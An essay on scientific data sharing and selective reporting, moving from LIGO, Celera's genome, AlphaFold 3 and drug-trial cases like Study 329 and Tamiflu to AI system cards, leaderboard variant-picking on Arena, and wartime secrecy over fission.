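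### LIGO and its noise

The physicists who finally detected gravitational waves let outsiders check more. LIGO, the American observatory, has two detectors about 3,000 kilometres apart, in Washington State and Louisiana. Its scientists had tested themselves with fake signals. In 2010 a few members secretly inserted one into the data, and the rest drafted a paper on it before learning it was fake. In September 2015 the detectors recorded a real wave from two merging black holes. When LIGO announced it the following February, it also released the data from around the event, with software and instructions for analysing them.

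A group at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen took up the offer. Creswell and colleagues (2017) subtracted LIGO's published waveform for the predicted wave from each detector's record. The remainder should be noise, and noise at two distant sites should be unrelated. But the remainders at the two sites matched, with the same delay of about seven thousandths of a second as the wave. This raised the possibility that LIGO had not properly separated its signal from its noise.

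Ian Harry, a LIGO physicist, replied within days that some of the matching came from the way the group had processed the data. Other physicists reanalysed the released data. Green and Moffat, two Canadian physicists outside LIGO, found no unexplained link between the two sites' noise. Nielsen and colleagues (2019) found matching leftovers when they subtracted the waveform LIGO had published, but no significant match when they subtracted the best-fitting one. *New Scientist* had already reported that LIGO prepared the figure in its announcement as an illustration, and that the waveform in it was not the best fit from the formal analysis. So the Copenhagen group had noticed a real fault in how LIGO presented the discovery, but not in the discovery itself.

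The Copenhagen group did not concede and published a rebuttal in 2019, but few other physicists now doubt the detection. In August 2017 LIGO and Virgo, a detector in Italy, had also picked up two colliding neutron stars. A satellite recorded a burst of gamma rays from the same event about two seconds later, and telescopes around the world then found its afterglow. Reanalysing LIGO's files could not have provided that check, because everyone who uses the files has to trust LIGO's calibration of its own detectors. But without the files, other physicists could not have tested the group's doubts for themselves.

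### A scarce thing that is easy to copy

An outsider who wanted to reproduce a leading AI model would be worse off than Boyle's readers were. Stanford University's AI Index estimated that the computing for Gemini Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023, cost about $191 million. Cottier and colleagues (2024), of the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had been growing 2.4-fold a year. These are outsiders' estimates, since companies seldom publish the figures, but at that rate the most expensive runs now cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone reproducing a model would need technical details as well as money. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, observe that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, and closed-model companies describe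 these only in outline.

Training gets cheaper with time. In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, retrained the company's 2019 model GPT-2 in a day for $672. He used different training data because OpenAI had never released the original set, so this was closer to a replication than a reproduction. He also did it five years after the original, when nobody's safety depended on GPT-2.

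Most of the claims in a system card are about the finished model, which can be tested without retraining it. Unlike a collider, a model can be copied, because its weights are a file. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and takes up about 700 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Running it needs a server with about eight high-end chips, which a university can rent for some tens of dollars an hour. A company could give copies to two rival teams at almost no cost, much as CERN has two detectors.

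Closed models are therefore scarce because their owners choose to restrict access, and they should have reasons for doing so. The commercial argument against publishing the weights is strong, since a rival could run the model and sell access to it. It is weaker against lending a copy to a university laboratory under contract. There is also a security risk, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards. Computing power is physically scarce, and a tester who sends a million requests occupies chips that paying customers want, but that is a reason to ration testing or charge for it. A company might also prefer that nobody find embarrassing results, though it is unlikely to give that reason publicly.

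Easy copying also gives companies a reason for caution that physicists don't have. A visiting astronomer leaves the telescope behind, but a company that hands over its model's weights can't be sure that the borrower deleted every copy, and it can't undo a leak. This is a reason to bring the tester to the model, as Huygens came to the pump in London, perhaps with a trusted intermediary or a sealed computer in between.

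Visiting evaluators will need more than a login. The London pump worked reliably only after Hooke took charge of it, and evaluators may also need an engineer who knows which settings and tools bring out a model's full ability. If the company supplies that engineer and decides who may visit, Hobbes's complaint about the master of the place also applies to the company.

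## What happened when companies published results and withheld the data or code?

In February 2001, two rival groups published drafts of the human genome, the sequence of about 2.9 billion chemical letters in human DNA. The International Human Genome Sequencing Consortium, a group of publicly funded laboratories, published in *Nature*, and anyone could download its sequence from GenBank, a free public database. Celera Genomics, a company led by the biologist Craig Venter, published in *Science* but kept its sequence on its own website and limited how much visitors could download.

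The consortium had agreed at a meeting in Bermuda in 1996 to release new sequence every day. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the practice to biologists studying a nematode worm, who shared unfinished data to coordinate their work and control its quality. Celera made its money by selling access to genetic data. *Revisiting the independence of the publicly and privately funded drafts* (Cozzarelli, 2003) notes that Celera combined the consortium's free data with its own to assemble its draft.

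*Science* normally required authors to deposit their sequences in GenBank or one of its partner databases, but its editors agreed to different terms with Celera and released them in December 2000. Academics could download up to a million letters a week for free, a rate at which the whole human genome would have taken about 56 years. To download more, they needed a senior member of their institution to sign a promise that nobody would pass the data on. Researchers at other companies could examine the sequence if they signed an agreement not to redistribute it or commercialise their results.

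### Hobson's choice

According to Genome Biology (2000), Donald Kennedy, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, felt he had no real choice but to find terms Celera would accept, because otherwise the data might stay private. Celera had some reason to worry about putting the sequence in GenBank. American copyright law doesn't protect a collection of facts, as the Supreme Court had ruled in a 1991 case about telephone directories, so a rival could have copied the sequence and sold it. Kennedy also made Celera hand over a copy of its database, which *Science* would release if the company later tightened access. In a statement that appeared in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Celera Submits Genome Draft*, the editors of *Science* said any scientist could still use the sequence to confirm the paper's conclusions.

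Kennedy's opponents supplied some evidence for his view. John Sulston, who ran the consortium's laboratory near Cambridge, complains in *The Common Thread* (Sulston, 2002) that in October 2000 the American Society of Human Genetics gave Celera a share of an award for sequencing the genome when only the company's subscribers could see its data. He calls this "awards by press release". A few months later he read Celera's paper and concluded that its method had not lived up to the company's claims and that its draft depended heavily on the public one. Sulston was a competitor, so his verdict deserves somewhat less weight. But he could criticize the work in detail only because Celera had published a detailed paper.

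He still thought the terms unacceptable. Data usually support a paper's result, but here the sequence was the result. Nobody could redistribute Celera's data, so nobody could merge them into the public databases that biologists searched. Ewan Birney, who worked on one of those databases, told Smaglik (2000) that the deal was "bad for bioinformatics, but palatable for single gene biology". Someone studying one gene needs only a small piece of the genome, whereas Birney's colleagues needed all of it. The geneticist Michael Ashburner told the reviewing editors of *Science* that he would no longer review for the journal or submit papers to it if the deal went ahead. The consortium had also been expected to publish in *Science*, but on 7 December 2000 it sent its paper to *Nature*, whose editors wrote that nobody had yet shown a need to relax the conditions of access (Nature, 2001).

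Critics also feared that the Celera case would set a precedent, and a similar case soon followed. In April 2002 *Science* published a draft of the rice genome by the agricultural company Syngenta, which also kept the data on its own site. Earlier that year, as Russo reported in *Data-Sharing Forum Attracts a Crowd*, Kennedy had called the Celera case "an aberration" but declined to rule out another exception if the public benefit outweighed the harm of the precedent. He defended the Syngenta exception by arguing that rice was the world's most important food crop. In Genome Biology's *Publication with a pinch of privatization* (2002), Ashburner objected to companies wanting the standing of a scientific paper without its obligations, though he had no great quarrel with their keeping data private. He suggested that Syngenta "should be honest and take out a paid advertisement".

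In *Intellectual property rights and innovation* (2012), the economist Heidi Williams concluded that Celera's restrictions on its gene sequences reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%, although they lasted two years at most. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each of the 1,682 genes that Celera had sequenced before the public project did, against 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. Celera's genes might have been less interesting, so Williams also compared the same genes before and after they became free, and genes that Celera had held for longer and shorter periods. Her estimate leaves out any benefit from Celera's competition, which may have pushed the public project to finish sooner. It also measures how far people built on the data, not whether they could check them.

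Celera stopped selling its genome data in 2005. Progress Educational Trust's *Celera to stop charging for genome data* reported that the company promised to put 30 billion letters of human, mouse and rat sequence into public databases. By then, much of it duplicated data that was already free.

### What authors owe in exchange for credit

The Celera dispute led the National Research Council, an arm of the American National Academies, to set up a committee of university and company scientists on what authors in the life sciences must share. The committee's report, *Sharing Publication-Related Data and Materials* (2003), describes publication as a *quid pro quo* in which authors receive credit in exchange for disclosing their findings. Authors therefore owe readers whatever they need to verify or replicate the work, in a form other scientists can build on. The committee called this the "uniform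 principle for sharing integral data and materials expeditiously", or UPSIDE.

The duty falls equally on authors in universities, government and companies. The committee argued that companies benefit from publishing, since it brings them publicity, a better reputation with investors and partners, and recruits who want to publish. Exempting some authors would also weaken the system, because readers could no longer assume that every paper had met the same standard.

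Under Principle 1, authors should provide the data, algorithms or other information "central or integral" to the publication, meaning whatever is necessary to support its major claims and let a skilled reader verify or replicate them. If the material is too large to print, authors should make it freely available elsewhere. They may withhold anything that isn't integral.

The committee used imaginary papers about kangaroos to show how a paper's claims limit what its authors must release. Authors who announce the complete kangaroo genome must release all of it. If they use the genome to report 57 new kinases (a kind of enzyme), they need release only those 57 sequences. But if they claim to have catalogued every kinase in the kangaroo, they must release the whole genome so that others can check that none is missing. For a paper announcing a useful new program, the committee asked for at least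 an executable file, which others can run without seeing the code, and preferably the code as well.

The Celera and Syngenta papers failed this standard. Their terms gave what the committee called "static" access, enough to verify the results but not to search the data, rearrange it or combine it with other data. Celera met the standard with a later paper in May 2002, which compared the human genome with one mouse chromosome. The company deposited that chromosome in the public databases and continued to sell the rest of the mouse genome by subscription.

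Mark Adams of Celera disagreed at the committee's workshop. He thought that a subscription could be sufficient access, much as libraries pay for journals. Journals and academics also often fell short of the principle. Of the 56 most-cited life-science and medical journals, 41% had a policy on depositing data, 2% had one on sharing software, and 45% had no sharing policy at all. In a survey of academic geneticists, 47% of those who had asked colleagues for data or materials behind a published paper said that at least one request had been refused in three years. Companies could reasonably reply that academics often broke the same rule.

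### A screening system without its code

In January 2020 *Nature* published a paper by researchers at Google and their partners on an AI system that reads mammograms, X-ray images of the breast. They reported that, on scans from American women, the system's false alarm rate was 5.7 percentage points lower than that of the doctors who had originally read the scans, and its rate of missed cancers was 9.4 points lower. They did not release the training code, because it depended too heavily on Google's internal tools and hardware, but they said their written description was detailed enough for others to replicate the work with public software.

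Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020) disagreed in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*. The system combined three neural networks, but its description omitted the learning rate for two of them. The learning rate sets how far a network changes at each training step. For one network, the description gave only the batch size, the number of examples processed at a time. It also omitted the settings for random alterations to the training images, which can considerably affect performance. Haibe-Kains and colleagues concluded that the paper had become "a promotion of a closed technology", a complaint similar to Ashburner's remark about advertisements.

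They accepted that medical scans are hard to share. When scans are withheld, they said, researchers should at least publish the system's prediction and the correct answer for each scan, so that others can redo the statistics, and let a few trained independent investigators see the data. McKinney, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2020) replied for Google that releasing patient data more widely changes the risks to patients. They added that the law on liability for medical AI was unsettled, and that attackers might be able to learn about the training data from a model's weights. These are good reasons to be careful with the scans and the trained model, but they don't explain why Google's original paper left out the learning rate.

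Under the 2003 principles, Google owed outsiders access to its system as well as a better description of it. The system was integral because Google's main claim was that this particular system read scans better than doctors. To check that claim, outsiders needed to run the system on scans that Google hadn't chosen. Google could have largely allowed this, while limiting the risks it described, by lending the system to an independent hospital under contract.

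Some medical researchers now follow part of the advice. *Beyond Size and Growth* (2025), which describes a lung-cancer screening system, cites Haibe-Kains and colleagues and includes the system's predictions and the code that evaluates them. The developers withhold the model's code, partly because of its "dependencies on internal tooling and infrastructure", almost the same words Google had used. Readers can therefore recompute the published figures but can't try the system on a new patient. Other researchers openly give a commercial reason. The code and weights for *A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography* (2025) are kept private to protect the system's "potential commercial viability". *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026), a preprint, offers academics the model and selected code, but the researchers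 decide requests case by case and take commercial considerations into account.

### AlphaFold 3

*Nature* faced a larger protest in May 2024, when it published the AlphaFold 3 paper without the model's code. The model, from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, predicts the shapes that proteins take when they bind to other molecules, including possible drugs. DeepMind had released the code for the previous version with its 2021 paper. For AlphaFold 3 it supplied pseudocode, a step-by-step description for programmers that a computer can't run, and a free web server. The server allowed ten predictions a day, using a short list of common molecules.

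Stephanie Wankowicz and nine other scientists wrote an open letter to *Nature*, and more than 1,000 people signed it. They pointed out that the paper claimed to predict how drug-like molecules bind to proteins, but the server did not accept new molecules of that kind. So outsiders could not test one of the paper's central claims. On this point the terms were worse than Celera's, which let academics verify the sequence, though it took patience. Roland Dunbrack, one of the ten, had reviewed the paper for the journal. According to the letter, he repeatedly asked for the code and never received it.

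The editors of *Nature* defended the decision in an editorial later that month. They argued that journals should engage with companies because companies pay for most of the world's research and development, and much of this work never reaches a journal. Kennedy had said much the same about Celera. The editors also listed biosecurity risk, the possibility that someone could use research to cause biological harm, among the factors they weigh when authors want to withhold code.

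Within days of the paper's publication, DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use in six months, and it did so in November 2024. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial purposes, but researchers had to apply for the weights, which Google granted to academics at its discretion. The quick promise suggests that the editors could have bargained harder, although outsiders don't know what they asked for. The release still fell short of the 2003 principles, which give company researchers the same rights as university researchers.

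The pseudocode proved useful. By the end of November 2024 the Chinese company Baidu, the start-up Chai Discovery and a group at MIT had each released a model of similar design. Their success supports the editors' view that a careful description can let others replicate a method. But the work required a great deal of computing power, and a rival model's good performance doesn't establish that AlphaFold 3 achieved the scores in its paper.

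### A language model goes to reviewers

In September 2025 *Nature* published a paper on DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained to reason through problems before answering. The journal's news staff described it as the first major large language model to go through peer review. *Nature* published the reports of all eight reviewers with the authors' replies. At the reviewers' request, DeepSeek added information about its training data and the model's safety, which the January preprint had barely covered.

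DeepSeek had put R1's weights online in January, so anyone, including the reviewers, could run the model. It kept the training data private, which limited what the reviewers could settle. They asked whether R1 had learned from the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek answered that it had not copied OpenAI's reasoning examples, though its base model had learned from web pages that may have contained AI-written text. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, told the journal's news staff that he couldn't be completely sure, but he found the answer plausible because other laboratories had got good results from DeepSeek's method without OpenAI's data.

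Conferences, where most AI research appears, ask for less than the 2003 committee did. NeurIPS, one of the largest, requires authors to complete a checklist. Under the 2025 version, access to a closed model may be limited, for instance to registered users, but other researchers should have "some path to reproducing or verifying the results". Reviewers cannot reject a paper just because its authors withhold code, unless the code is central to the contribution. That exception is close to the committee's idea of integral material, but "some path" can mean very little. It could be an account on a company's public service, which may be running a different model a month later.

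### Is a system card a publication?

None of these rules applies to a system card, because a company publishes it without submitting it to anyone. It is harder to say whether the 2003 principles should apply anyway.

The committee's wording counts against applying its principles to cards. It studied only issues that arise once authors submit a paper, and excluded unreviewed data that people post on websites before formal publication. It explained Principle 1 as what authors owe in return for the credit they get from publishing in a peer-reviewed journal. A company that doesn't publish in a journal does without the judgement of referees, so it arguably owes nothing in return. On this view a card is product literature. Ashburner, who was strict about sharing, was content for companies to keep their data as long as they didn't also claim the standing of a scientific paper. Companies also choose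 to include much of what a card contains, and might make fewer statements if they had to release the evidence for each one.

However, a card brings a company nearly everything the committee said companies gain from publishing. It impresses investors, customers and possible recruits, and researchers cite its figures in their own papers. The company also wants readers to believe the card as they would a scientific paper. If receiving credit creates the duty to share, the company has that duty.

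A stronger argument is that customers and governments act on the safety claims in a card, and no referee has reviewed the evidence first. The committee worried that readers couldn't trust a literature in which some authors were exempt from the rules, and that worry is greater for a card than for a paper in *Science*. Readers can disbelieve whatever a company doesn't support, but a government deciding whether a model is safe enough to sell still needs to find out whether it is.

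Sending every card to a journal would be impractical. DeepSeek's paper appeared eight months after the model, and Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026. A company could still apply Principle 1 to its own cards, and the kangaroo examples suggest the burden would often be small. For Anthropic's claim about the known software flaws that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered, the integral material is the list of flaws, the instructions and tools the model received, and the rule for counting a rediscovery. Publishing the list would reveal little because the flaws were already public. The claim about blocked requests would need little more than the underlying counts.

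To support the statement that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as before, Anthropic would have to show which attacks it tried and which ones worked. Publishing that evidence could help people get past the safeguards. Anthropic could instead show it to an external evaluator in confidence, or make a narrower claim, such as the share of a described set of attacks that each version stopped.

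## How did medicine get hold of drug companies' trial data?

Rules about what a published paper must share don't apply to results a company never publishes. Drug companies run most of the trials on their own medicines, hold the records and profit when the results are good, much as AI companies do with their models. But drug companies must report trials to a regulator before they can sell a new drug, and researchers eventually used the regulator's files to find results missing from medical journals.

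### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

In the United States, a company must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in an application to sell a drug. The company states in advance what it will measure and how it will analyse the results, and later submits the results with the raw data. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, took the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants, covering 74 trials and 12,564 patients, and searched for the matching journal articles.

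| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) reported success, but the FDA judged 38 of the full set of 74 trials (51%) to be positive.

The drugs also looked more effective in journals than in the FDA's records. Turner and colleagues compared effect sizes, meaning the difference between the average results on the drug and on placebo, divided by the spread of patients' scores. The average effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's records and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. Each of the 12 antidepressants beat placebo in the FDA's data, but doctors had reason to think they worked better than they did. Turner and colleagues could not tell how far the companies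 were responsible and how far journal editors had turned down dull results. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review, identified the same problem in the treatment of 40 conditions.

### How a failed trial becomes a success

The simplest way to hide a trial's results is not to publish them. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal named this the "file drawer problem" in 1979. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one like it less than once in 20 tries. If a hundred teams tested a useless treatment, about five would therefore find a difference by luck. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) recounts the worst case Rosenthal imagined, in which journals contain those five studies and the other 95 stay in the drawer.

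A company can also publish a trial but change which result it presents as the main one. Trials measure many things, and the protocol, the plan written beforehand, says which result will count as the main one. In the 11 articles that presented a negative or questionable trial as positive, that result was not significant. Nine omitted it, two gave it a minor place, and all 11 presented a more favourable result as the main one.

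Authors can report the main result honestly and still describe it misleadingly. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* covers 105 antidepressant trials, including the original 74. Journals published 15 of the negative trials with results that were still recognisably negative. But many doctors read only the abstract, and in five of these papers the abstract concluded that the treatment was effective.

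An article that reports results selectively can still contain only accurate numbers. Another researcher could recompute the figures from the authors' data and notice nothing wrong. To catch the selective reporting, she needs a list of the trials and measures that was written before anyone knew the results.

### Study 329

In the 1990s SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, tested its antidepressant paroxetine (sold as Paxil) on 275 depressed teenagers in a trial called Study 329. Each took paroxetine, placebo or an older drug called imipramine. The protocol named two main measures of improvement, and paroxetine did not beat placebo on either. A 1998 company memo advised that it would be "commercially unacceptable" to state that the drug had not been shown to work.

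The paper that followed in 2001 concluded that paroxetine was generally well tolerated and effective in adolescents. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a writer at a medical communications company produced every draft, with limited input from the named authors. Jureidini, McHenry and Mansfield (2008) counted 27 measures of improvement in the trial, four of which favoured paroxetine.

Outsiders got the records through the courts. New York's attorney general sued GSK for consumer fraud in 2004, and the settlement required the company to publish its trial results. More than 6,000 pages of its internal report on Study 329 became public. *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression* (Sugarman, Loree and colleagues, 2014) could then analyse a complete set of the company's paroxetine trials for the first time.

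Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015), in *Restoring Study 329*, reanalysed the trial according to its original protocol. Patients' scores on the main depression scale fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers also read some of the original case report forms, on which the trial's doctors had recorded what happened to each patient. Some entries under labels such as "mood lability" described suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The 2001 paper had listed five such cases on paroxetine under "emotional lability", but the reanalysis counted 11 patients with suicidal or self-harming behaviour. GSK showed the forms only through a remote desktop, one screen at a time, which was so slow that the team checked the forms of only 34% of the patients, according to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*.

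Access to the records let researchers refute the paper's claim, but nobody had the job of correcting it, and the paper is still in circulation. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges and allegations that included unlawfully promoting Paxil for adolescents and helping to publish a misleading article. The journal attached a warning, called an expression of concern, only in 2025, after a lawyer sued its owner and publisher. By then other papers had cited the article 451 times, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed the suit in March 2026 and that the journal was still investigating the following month. The same lawyer has since sued again, this time to make the publisher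 warn buyers, according to Demasi's *Elsevier sued over continued sale of discredited Study 329*.

### Tamiflu

Governments spent heavily on stocks of the influenza drug oseltamivir, sold as Tamiflu (Britain paid £424 million). Much of the case for it rested on a 2003 article that reported that the drug cut hospital admissions by 59%. The article pooled ten trials funded by the manufacturer, Roche, only two of which had appeared in journals.

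The Cochrane Collaboration, an international network that reviews medical evidence, relied on this article until 2009, when the Japanese paediatrician Keiji Hayashi pointed out that readers couldn't check it. The Cochrane reviewers asked the article's authors for the data, who referred them to Roche. Roche offered data under a confidentiality agreement that would have kept the agreement itself secret, and the reviewers refused. Roche then promised full reports but supplied only parts of them. In 2013 the reviewers received the complete clinical study reports, which are a company's own detailed accounts of its trials and can each run to thousands of pages.

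In *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*, Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014) used these reports and regulators' comments instead of journal articles. They found that oseltamivir shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3, and caused nausea and vomiting in some patients. They found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital.

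A group with an unrestricted grant from Roche then analysed the trials and reached a more favourable view. It confirmed that symptoms ended about a day earlier, but, as *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* explains, only in patients with laboratory-confirmed influenza. It also found fewer hospital admissions among those patients. The Cochrane reviewers had counted everyone who took the drug, including people who turned out not to have influenza. Their approach is useful to a doctor who must prescribe before test results arrive, while the Roche-funded group's is useful to someone who wants to know what the drug does to influenza. The Cochrane reviewers also suspected that the drug interferes with the antibody test used to identify infected patients, which would make the comparison unfair. Hanula and colleagues (2023) later pooled 15 trials and found no clear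 reduction in admissions even among infected patients.

The argument continued after the reports were released, but both sides now worked from the same trials and had to defend their choice of patients in public, whereas in 2009 one side held nearly all the data.

### Registration, reporting and release

In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish a trial only if its organisers had registered it publicly before enrolling the first patient. The rule took effect in July 2005. A registry shows which trials exist, so readers can find out which ones went unpublished. They can also compare a trial's entry with the published article to see whether the researchers changed the question. Mathieu and colleagues (2009) made this comparison for trials published in 2008. Of the 323 trials they examined, fewer than half had been registered before the trial ended with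 a clearly stated main outcome. In 31% of those, the main outcome in the article differed from the registered one.

The United States went further in 2007 with a law that requires sponsors of many trials to post results on a public website, generally within a year of finishing. Anderson and colleagues (2015) found that sponsors had posted results on time for 13% of 13,327 trials. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) looked at 4,209 later trials, after the government had tightened its rules, and found that sponsors had posted results for 64% of them, and on time for 41%. The FDA could fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day but had not fined anyone by then.

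Goldacre and colleagues (2018) found that commercial sponsors had reported results for 68% of the trials whose results were due on the European register, while non-commercial sponsors, such as universities, had done so for 11%. Drug companies have staff whose job is to satisfy regulators, and many universities had nobody doing this work.

These measures seem to have helped. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the 2008 comparison for four newer drugs. Journals had reported 47% of the negative trials accurately, up from 11%, and had exaggerated the effect size about half as much. Five negative trials of one drug, vilazodone, were never published, and none of the five has a registry number in the study's list. This is consistent with registration making trials harder to bury, but the study's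 30 trials are too few to show that the new rules caused the improvement.

The European Medicines Agency went furthest by publishing the clinical study reports themselves. It began releasing them on request in 2010, and in 2014 it adopted a policy of publishing them routinely for new drugs. The first reports published under that policy appeared in October 2016. The agency suspended most of this work in 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, and resumed it for new drugs in 2023.

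Companies objected that the reports contain trade secrets about how they design trials and win approval, and that rivals could use the data to get their own versions approved elsewhere. They also warned that readers might identify patients, and that careless reanalysis could frighten people away from good medicines. AbbVie and InterMune sued the agency in 2013 and later dropped their cases.

The agency has addressed some of these concerns by removing details that could identify patients, forbidding commercial use of what it publishes, and letting companies propose redactions, which it can refuse. In the first year it published about 1.3 million pages and, by its own account, removed commercial secrets from about 0.01% of them. When another company, PTC Therapeutics, sued to stop the agency from releasing a report, the European Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that a company must explain specifically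 how disclosure would harm it, and that a general appeal to confidentiality was not enough.

Careless reanalysis is harder to guard against with a rule. A critic with the records can make mistakes, but the company can use the same records to point them out. Privacy justifies tighter control of individual patients' files than of reports, even though using a remote desktop slowed the work on Study 329.

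### The best of 27

AI companies can also choose which results to publish. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where users type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, and companies advertise high scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let companies test several unreleased variants of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they chose. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release in April 2025 by recording what anonymous models answered when asked who had made them.

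Choosing the best of many scores produces a flattering number even if the variants are equally good. Suppose 27 variants have the same true score, and each measured score differs from it by random noise that follows a bell curve. The chance that one variant's score lands less than two standard deviations above the true level is 0.977. The chance that all 27 do is

0.977²⁷ ≈ 0.54,

so there is a 46% chance that the best one lands higher than that. On average the best of the 27 scores about two standard deviations above its true level. A company that published only this score would be reporting a real measurement, but a misleading one.

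Singh and colleagues tested the effect by entering the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error on those scores imply a standard deviation of about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical entries would score about 22 points above their average by chance.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's operators pointed out that the two scores were within each other's margin of error. They are right, but a company can take advantage of a difference that is pure noise. The operators also objected to a simulation in which private testing raised scores by up to 100 points. They said the size of the gain depended on a spread that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily, and Singh and colleagues do give inconsistent figures for the gain, about 100 points from 10 variants in one place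 and about 50 from 20 in another. The operators estimate a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, but the site's policy allows a score to settle after as few as 1,000 votes. Noise shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so at that minimum the 11 points would become about 19, close to the figure from the duplicate entries.

The operators' best argument is that a lucky score doesn't last, because once a model is public, new users vote on it and its score drifts back towards the true level. They also think that finding a company's best variant is part of what a benchmark is for. Both points are fair, but a launch announcement uses the score from the first day, and other companies' variants may have had fewer chances to be lucky. The operators replied that any company may test as many variants as the site has room for, and that they had helped Cohere, the AI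 company where several of the critics work, to test nine. Singh and colleagues saw no private entries from academic laboratories.

Arena changed some of its rules, and its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Companies may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant before testing ends. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every score, which would have worked much like a trial registry. Arena publishes every score only for models already on public release, and companies can't stop those tests once they have begun.

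### What a drug trial has that a model test lacks

Turner and colleagues could count the missing trials because companies had to give the FDA a list of all their trials to sell their drugs. No regulator holds a comparable list of the tests that AI companies run, although some recent laws let authorities ask for documents. Singh and colleagues had to infer the number of private variants from outside, and they could not see the variants' scores.

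A drug is also a fixed product, so the paroxetine in the trial was the same molecule as the paroxetine at the pharmacy, but an AI company can submit one version of a model for testing and release another. The Llama 4 model that took second place on Arena was a version that Meta had customised to please human voters, as Arena's operators acknowledged in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. When they tested the version that people could download, it came 32nd, a far bigger drop than noise could explain. Arena now requires a company that announces a score before release to confirm in writing that it tested the model it will release.

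Depression trials share an accepted rating scale, and the FDA can hold a company to the measure it named in advance. AI developers have no agreed way to measure whether a model is honest or safe. A registry of AI tests could still require a company to state beforehand which test it will run, on which checkpoint, and what result would count as failure. Companies would object that they test daily while a model is in training, and that registering every test would overwhelm readers with trivial entries. Requiring registration only for tests that support claims in a system card would answer most of that objection.

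Model tests are often easier to repeat than drug trials. Repeating Study 329 would have meant recruiting another 275 depressed teenagers, but anyone with an account can rerun many benchmarks on a released model within hours. Registration would therefore add most where outsiders can't repeat the test, such as when a company tests an unreleased checkpoint or a model with its safeguards switched off.

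## What did earlier fights over secrecy for security reasons show?

Drug companies withheld trial results to protect their sales, but governments and scientists have sometimes withheld research for a more serious reason, which is that publishing it might help someone kill people. AI companies give the same reason for keeping the weights of their most capable models private. Scientists have argued before about whether this danger justifies secrecy, in the cases of nuclear fission, ciphers and bird flu.

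### Szilard's letter

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard was afraid of nuclear weapons years before anyone knew how to make one. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only among themselves. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that leading British physicists found scientific secrecy alien. They also suspected that Szilard wanted to make money, because he had patented his ideas, although he had persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret.

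In January 1939 Szilard learned that physicists had split the uranium nucleus. If each split released more than one neutron, those neutrons might split further nuclei, and the chain reaction could drive a power station or a bomb. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group in Paris, that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject. He promised to cable if his American colleagues agreed. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had already told Szilard his opinion, which was "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that they had both wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while he himself thought it meant assuming the worst.

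The French heard nothing for weeks, and in March they published the first evidence that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia, then asked the journal to hold them after Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted Fermi. At the end of the month, Szilard's friends cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still submit papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Manuscripts would still circulate among laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark, so some expert criticism would continue.

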